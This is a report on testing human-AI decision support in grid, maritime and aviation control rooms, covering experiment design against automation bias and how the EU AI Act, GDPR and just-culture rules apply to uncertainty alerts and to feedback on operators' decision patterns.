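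### AI4REALNET's evaluation plan

AI4REALNET plans to test its tools with people on all three of its networks, using the InteractiveAI platform. The platform's screen has panels for context (the current state of the network), a timeline, alerts and recommendations. If alerts about overloads and alerts about the AI's confidence share a panel, designers will need to make clear whether each alert is about the network or the AI's advice.

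According to CORDIS, the plan contains 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. Some indicators concern only the AI, such as how well it scales. Others measure how the network recovers after software agents simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures. For people, the plan covers workload, trust, usability, collaboration, learning and long-term effects.

Researchers who test all 62 indicators at the usual 5% level should expect about three significant results even if the tool had no effect. It would help to name one main measure in advance, such as the share of wrong recommendations that operators correct.

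CORDIS's report on the project's work up to September 2025 describes protocols for tests with people but gives no results from them. None of the public deliverables that CORDIS lists is a report on such tests.

AINETUS continues the project's software as open source, with contributors including RTE, TenneT and several research institutes. It uses Grid2Op for simulation and connects to OperatorFabric, a program that sends notifications to control rooms. LF Energy's "Sandbox" label for AINETUS refers to its stage in the project life cycle, not to an exploration sandbox in the software.

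### TenneT's designs for different time frames

GridOptions gives operators a prepared set of remedies, but they cannot ask it to change one. Koster and colleagues designed three ways for operators and AI to work out a remedy together, depending on how much time is left.

| Time frame | Main difficulty | What the operator does | What the AI does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real time | Little time | Limits the search, for example to one region | Quickly finds options, from which the operator picks one |
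| Same day | Moderately uncertain forecasts | Fixes one part of the plan, then asks for the next | Adds further steps for use as conditions change |
| Day ahead | Weather forecasts that diverge | Selects two forecasts and looks for a plan that suits both | Finds remedies for each and tests them under the other |

The day-ahead design offers part of what an exploration sandbox would, since it shows whether a remedy still works when the forecast is wrong. In the same-day design, the system keeps recalculating the adopted plan and alerts the operator when it stops working well. This alert is about the plan rather than the AI's confidence, which may make it more useful because the operator knows what to reconsider. None of the designs includes mirroring.

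A prototype screen puts all three on one timeline, from the present to 48 hours ahead. The top panel shows expected congestion, the middle panel shows the plans the operator has chosen, and the bottom panel shows the calculations the operator has requested. An operator could explore a problem the day before, narrow down the remedies as the forecast improves, and have a plan ready if the line overloads. This would help with the two-minute decisions described earlier, because the operator would do most of the thinking at a quieter time.

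Koster and colleagues do not report a test of the prototype, so it is unclear whether operators would keep up with several unfinished plans during a busy shift.

### What ships' officers want and fear

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) surveyed people with seafaring experience about an AI assistant that helps avoid collisions. Of the 166 people who opened the online survey, 66 completed it. About half of these 66 were captains or officers of the watch, who are in charge of navigation during their shift.

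Respondents liked the idea of a tool that would give young officers confidence, help people understand the traffic around them, and leave more time to consider information unavailable to the assistant. They also feared that it would weaken officers' skills. One wrote that the officer "would stop thinking by himself", and another that junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic. Others worried about failed sensors, jammed or faked GPS signals, and long sequences of encounters that the assistant might handle badly.

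Respondents looked at still images of a simple encounter and a crowded one, first without the assistant's advice and then with it. They trusted the assistant about equally in both encounters, and most said its advice had not changed what they intended to do. But the assistant was always right, and respondents mostly judged the situations correctly without it. The survey is therefore better evidence of their hopes and fears than of how they would act. Testing those fears would take an experiment that uses faulty inputs and follows junior officers for months.

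### Separating the three features

The chemical-plant experiment added one feature at a time in a fixed order. Nobody used AI advice with paper procedures, so the experiment cannot show how much of the confusion came from having two sets of instructions on the screen.

A factorial experiment avoids this by testing every combination of features. Switching alerts, the sandbox and mirroring on or off gives eight versions of the interface. Every participant counts towards all three comparisons, because each feature is on for half the participants and off for the rest.

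It also shows whether the features work better together. Suppose operators correct 50% of wrong recommendations with neither alerts nor a sandbox, 60% with alerts alone, 55% with a sandbox alone and 75% with both. If the two effects only added up, the last figure would be 65%, so the combination adds another 10 percentage points. Perhaps operators who have seen the AI fail in the sandbox know what to do when an alert arrives. But detecting this extra effect takes about four times as many participants as detecting an effect of the same size from one feature.

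Operators tested without a feature also need a fair substitute. Those who spend two hours in a sandbox get two hours of practice with the network, so the others should practise for two hours without the AI. Operators without mirroring should have a review of the same length that leaves out their personal patterns. Otherwise, researchers might credit the feature with the benefits of extra training.

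The test cases should include right and wrong recommendations, each with and without an alert. Researchers can decide which recommendations are wrong by running every remedy through a detailed simulator under several forecasts. They could call a recommendation wrong if it leaves an overload that another available remedy would have prevented.

How often the AI should be wrong is harder to decide. If it is wrong in a quarter of cases, operators will become more suspicious than they would be on a real grid. At 2%, each operator would see only one error in 50 cases on average. One compromise is to make errors rare in the early sessions, while operators form habits, and more common in the last session, when researchers measure the result.

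Besides trust and reliance, researchers should measure the safety and cost of the final remedy and the time it took. To measure situation awareness, asking operators which line will overload next is better than asking how aware they feel, since people judge their own awareness poorly.

### Why the first session can mislead

Wang and Baiocchi write that people who keep using a tool may check its advice less and less, tire of its alerts, or learn when to trust it. In the first two cases, a short experiment makes the tool look better than it will be in daily use, while in the third it makes the tool look worse.

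Comparing an operator's first week with their twelfth does not show which of these is happening. If alerts seem to help less in week 12, operators may have started to ignore them, or that week's problems may have been easier. Wang and Baiocchi propose giving people the tool at different times, which avoids this confusion because someone who first gets alerts in week 12 faces the same problems as someone who has had them since week 1.

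Their method assumes that the tool stays the same throughout the trial, so engineers could not retrain the AI during it. It also assumes that one person's decisions do not depend on whether colleagues have the tool. That is doubtful in a control room, where an operator with alerts may pass a warning to a colleague without them. Testing operators individually in a training simulator would reduce this problem.

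### A trial with 64 operators

Suppose several grid companies let 64 qualified operators take part in six simulator sessions over twelve weeks. Before the first session, a random half explore the AI in a sandbox while the others practise without it. In every session, all operators predict line loads before acting. Afterwards, a random half see their own prediction errors, and the others get an ordinary review.

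The researchers also randomly assign 16 operators to each of four alert schedules, balanced across the sandbox and mirroring groups. Each session has 40 recommendations. Two are wrong in each of the first five sessions, and eight are wrong in the last. The monitor flags five of those eight. The results in the table are invented.

| Alert schedule | Sessions 1–5 | Session 6 | Wrong advice corrected in session 6 |
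| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | Off | Off | 50% |
| Late start | Off | On | 64% |
| Always | On | On | 56% |
| Withdrawn | On | Off | 42% |

Operators who see alerts for the first time in session 6 correct 14 percentage points more errors than those who never have them. After five sessions of use, this gain falls to 6 points. Operators who lose the alerts do 8 points worse than those who never had them, which suggests that they have stopped checking for themselves. The three errors without an alert would help to confirm this. If the "always" group corrects fewer of them than the "never" group, its members have come to assume that no alert means no error.

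However, 64 operators are too few to establish differences of this size. Some operators are better at catching errors than others, so eight decisions by one person provide less information than eight decisions by different people. If the correlation between one operator's decisions is 0.2, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two alert schedules only if the difference is at least about 27 points. For the sandbox and mirroring, which compare 32 operators with 32, the difference must be at least about 19 points. To detect the 14-point gain, the companies would need about 60 operators on each schedule, or 240 in total.

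A simpler plan would be to try all the combinations on trainees first and then test the most promising feature on the 64 operators. Half of them would have it throughout and half would never have it. Wang and Baiocchi note that this design can measure the total effect more efficiently, though it cannot separate the first impression from the effect of habit. The smallest difference it could detect would be about 19 points. Giving each operator hundreds of wrong recommendations would lower that only to about 16, so recruiting more operators would be better.

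## Which rules govern alerts to operators and data about them?

A company that runs such a trial, or uses these features in a live control room, must follow rules about the AI that advises its operators and about data on those operators. In the European Union, many rules of both kinds come from the AI Act, which bans a few uses of AI and sets extra requirements for uses it calls high-risk.

### What Article 14 requires

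Article 14 of the Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things the supplier must enable those people to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The article does not mention uncertainty alerts or sandboxes, so the last two columns of the table are an interpretation.

| The overseer must be able to | Uncertainty alert | Exploration sandbox |
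| --- | --- | --- |
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice anomalies | Helps if it is accurate | Helps |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output (automation bias) | Helps while the alert is on the screen | Helps if it includes bad recommendations |
| Interpret the output correctly | Helps if it gives the reason for the doubt | Helps |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Gives a reason to do so | Helps find an alternative |
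| Intervene, or stop the system safely | No | No |

Article 14 sets no minimum for how many wrong recommendations an overseer must catch. An alert could therefore satisfy the wording on automation bias and still make over-reliance worse, if operators checked less whenever no alert appeared. Mirroring might suit that requirement better, because an operator who sees that they accepted four of the last five wrong recommendations learns something about their own tendency to over-rely.

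The right to disregard advice does little to help an operator who has only two minutes to judge it. A stop button is similarly limited, since switching off an assistant that only gives advice is easy and safe for the software but doesn't relieve the overloaded line.

The company that uses the system also has duties. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that Article 26(2) makes it responsible for the overseers' competence, training, authority and support. An operator who has to justify every rejected recommendation to a manager has formal authority but may be reluctant to use it.

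### Which systems are high-risk?

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and it is unclear whether a congestion assistant is one. Annex III of the Act includes "safety components" in the supply of electricity, gas, water and heating, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a grid system falls under Annex III only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and the company using it has been formally identified as critical by a member state.

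Two of the draft's examples resemble a congestion assistant, but the draft classifies only one as high-risk. The high-risk system detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution or grid stability. The other system warns the control centre of a coming outage so that the operator can switch loads. It is not high-risk because it is one precaution among several and does not act by itself. This second example fits poorly with the draft's general rule that human involvement does not change whether a system is high-risk.

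Under the draft, companies should consider whether a backup could prevent the damage. A grid company could argue that protection equipment is such a backup, because it will disconnect an overloaded line whatever the assistant recommends. But disconnecting the line protects the line but not the customers, and it can start a cascade. The Act gives disruption of social and economic life as one reason for having this category. Eurelectric, the electricity industry's association, has asked for supportive algorithms to be left out.

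The Act exempts systems that only prepare for a decision, but an assistant that is a safety component doesn't qualify if it makes specific recommendations, which the European Commission does not count as preparation. Its supplier also can't avoid the rules by splitting the assistant and its uncertainty monitor into two products, because the draft treats parts that work together for a high-risk purpose as one system.

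Railways and aviation are not on the Annex III infrastructure list, but their AI systems can be high-risk under Annex I, which covers products that already have their own safety laws. The European Commission counts onboard train AI that monitors speed limits and prevents collisions as a safety component. An assistant that reschedules trains probably isn't a safety component if independent signalling keeps the trains apart.

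Even a high-risk rail system does not fall directly under Article 14, because rail is in Section B of Annex I, where only a few articles of the Act apply. The Commission has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rail rules. The rules for air traffic control work similarly, through Article 108 of the Act and the EU's civil aviation regulation.

The requirements apply directly to some process-plant systems. For example, if the law requires an outside body to assess the equipment, they apply to AI that predicts a dangerous rise in pressure and triggers a shutdown.

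### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* gives the new dates for the high-risk requirements:

- 2 December 2027 for Annex III, which includes grids and the monitoring of workers
- 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

The duty to consider these requirements in rail and aviation rules has applied since July 2026. The Omnibus also extended that duty to seven more articles of the civil aviation regulation, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

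Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* states that a high-risk system already in service before the requirements apply to it must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The article does not say whether retraining is a significant change, so a company that installs an assistant in early 2027 and retrains it every year cannot be sure that the assistant stays exempt.

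The guidelines on which AI systems are high-risk may also change. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) notes that the draft is not binding and that the final version is due by the end of 2026.

### EASA and human-AI teaming

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, is working out what these requirements mean for pilots and air traffic controllers. Its guidance sorts AI by how much authority it has. Level 1 is assistance, Level 2 is cooperation and collaboration between human and AI, and Level 3 is advanced automation, where the human may be elsewhere or absent. A tool that suggests how to keep two aircraft apart would be Level 1. CODA's high level of autonomy looks like Level 2.

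In a summary of its approach, EASA asks for a "clear and workable human role" that covers training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery. It adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. By including recovery, EASA goes further than the wording of Article 14. A controller who overrides the AI still has to find another way to separate the aircraft, so under this approach designers would have to plan for what happens after the override.

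EASA began turning the guidance into rules in 2025. Its first proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and follows the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to each area of aviation.

### Emotions, fatigue and stress

Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) explains that, since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, and Freshfields lists facial expressions, posture and typing patterns as examples. A system that judged a dispatcher's mood from their typing would therefore be emotion recognition. A message telling dispatchers that they take more risk late at night is not, because it is based on a record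 of which remedies they chose, which is not biometric data.

Recital 18, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, classes fatigue as a physical state, like pain, and not as an emotion. It gives the example of systems that detect fatigue in pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. A camera that detects a grid operator falling asleep should therefore be outside the ban.

Stress is harder to classify because the recital doesn't list it as either an emotion or a physical state. It raises the heart rate, but it is also a feeling, and the European Commission wants the word "emotions" read broadly. If stress is an emotion, AI4REALNET's electrocardiogram module would be allowed to classify operators' stress at work only under the medical or safety exception, and the module would probably still be high-risk.

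That exception is narrow. According to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), it does not cover general wellbeing, so a system that detects burnout or depression at work remains banned. Measuring a controller's stress during heavy traffic to prevent collisions is more likely to qualify than recording it through every shift. It is therefore still uncertain whether the law permits real-time assessment of stress, as CODA assumes.

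### Telling a dispatcher about late-night risk

Annex III also includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour. Whether a mirroring system falls into this category depends largely on who sees the results. The table applies the draft guidelines to several versions of the late-night message.

| What the system does | Likely status |
| --- | --- |
| Tells only the dispatcher, to support their work | Not high-risk |
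| Also tells a supervisor or coach | High-risk |
| Uses the pattern to decide who works nights | High-risk |
| Checks anonymised past decisions for inconsistencies | Exempt |
| Detects drowsiness, purely for safety | Not high-risk as worker monitoring |
| Adds that drowsiness record to the dispatcher's appraisal | High-risk |

The first version is not high-risk because the European Commission excludes systems that support workers without pressing them to produce more and that alert nobody else in the organisation. Its example is software that shows only the salesperson how their results compare with the company average.

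The Act also exempts AI that detects "decision-making patterns", which could include mirroring, unless the system profiles people. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as someone's performance, reliability or behaviour. In the draft's example, a system that looks for inconsistencies in hiring loses the exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters. A system that reports one dispatcher's habits to a manager would lose it for the same reason.

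These rules make it harder to give feedback through a coach or respected colleague, the approach that seemed to help truck drivers and clinicians most. A system that sends its results to a coach becomes high-risk because it informs someone else in the organisation. If a dispatcher receives the results privately and chooses to discuss them with a colleague, that probably does not make the system high-risk.

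Sandboxes raise the same issue. AI that scores voluntary training and shows the result only to the employee is not high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if the score affects promotion or whether someone keeps their job. Operators who know they could lose their jobs over a bad result are also unlikely to try risky ideas.

### Data protection and informing workers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the dispatcher's decision record even if the AI Act imposes no high-risk duties. The company needs a legal basis for processing the record, and consent is usually a weak one because employees may not feel free to refuse. The company has to tell dispatchers what it collects and why, and they can ask for a copy of their data. It cannot simply reuse data collected for learning to discipline them. Systematic monitoring will often also require a formal assessment of the risks to the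 people monitored.

Telling an operator "you are tired" is legally riskier than telling them "you chose a low margin", because an inference about fatigue may count as health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than other personal data.

Mirroring an operator's decision patterns requires keeping data for a long time, but the GDPR lets a company keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires. A record of errors in predicting line load is easier to justify than a record of late-shift patterns, because the errors show up within weeks, while a late-shift pattern can take more than eighteen months to establish.

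Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. National law can require more. In Germany, the works council generally has to agree before an employer introduces technology that monitors workers' behaviour or performance.

*AI at Work* (Lazaro Cabrera and Maier, 2025) cites an OECD survey in which over 70% of managers said their firms used at least one automated tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate employees. Dispatchers may therefore reasonably ask whether a new learning tool will also be used to judge them.

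### When the employer knows about the risk

Dispatchers who fear punishment may avoid the system, explain away their results or change how they work to look better in the record. Keeping the results private reduces that fear. But European law requires employers to protect safety at work, and grid companies have to keep the power system secure. If a company has evidence that someone is dangerously tired and does nothing, it may be held responsible for any accident that follows.

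A dispatcher who is nodding off at 04:40 is an immediate danger, so a supervisor should be able to send a replacement without starting a disciplinary case. A statistical pattern from past shifts is rarely so clear, and one that could be due to chance is a poor reason to take someone off nights.

The company can also reduce fatigue without knowing who is most affected. European rules already require air traffic control providers to manage controllers' fatigue through rosters and to consult them about those rosters.

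### Just culture and flight-data agreements

Aviation has dealt for decades with the conflict between learning from incidents and disciplining the staff involved. A 2014 EU regulation on reporting safety incidents defines "just culture". Under this principle, pilots, controllers and other front-line staff are not punished for decisions that match their training and experience, but gross negligence and deliberate violations are not tolerated. Employers generally may not penalise staff because of what an incident report contains.

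Mirroring records decisions automatically, so flight-data monitoring is a closer model. Airlines analyse recordings of speed, height and control movements to find problems such as landings that were too fast. EU rules require this for aeroplanes over 27 tonnes and say that the programme must not be punitive. The official guidance asks management and pilots' representatives to sign a document that settles

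- who may see data that identifies a crew
- how analysts can ask the crew what happened while protecting their identity
- when a pilot gets a briefing or extra training
- how long the airline keeps the data
- when confidentiality ends, for example after gross negligence or if a serious safety concern continues.

A grid company could adopt most of this. Operators could choose a trusted colleague to see the named results and coach people. That colleague would go to management only if a pattern exceeded a level agreed in advance and continued after coaching. Everyone would know the conditions for disclosure before recording began. The system would still be high-risk under the draft guidelines, because someone other than the operator would see the results.

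Control room operators are harder to keep anonymous than airline pilots. A large airline has thousands of pilots, while GridOptions had eight users at TenneT. In a group that small, colleagues may be able to work out who made a decision from its date and time alone.

### The American comparison

Flight-data monitoring is voluntary for airlines in the United States. Under a 2001 federal rule, the Federal Aviation Administration does not use data from an approved programme in enforcement action against an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Because that rule restricts only the regulator, pilots' protection from their employer comes mainly from agreements between airlines and unions. The EU rule, by contrast, requires airlines to keep their programmes non-punitive.

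US federal law normally limits train dispatchers to 9 hours of work in any 24-hour period at locations with two or more shifts, and to 12 hours at locations with only one. A company can follow this rule without scoring dispatchers or collecting data about their decisions. But the limit is the same whether a shift starts at 08:00 or 22:00.
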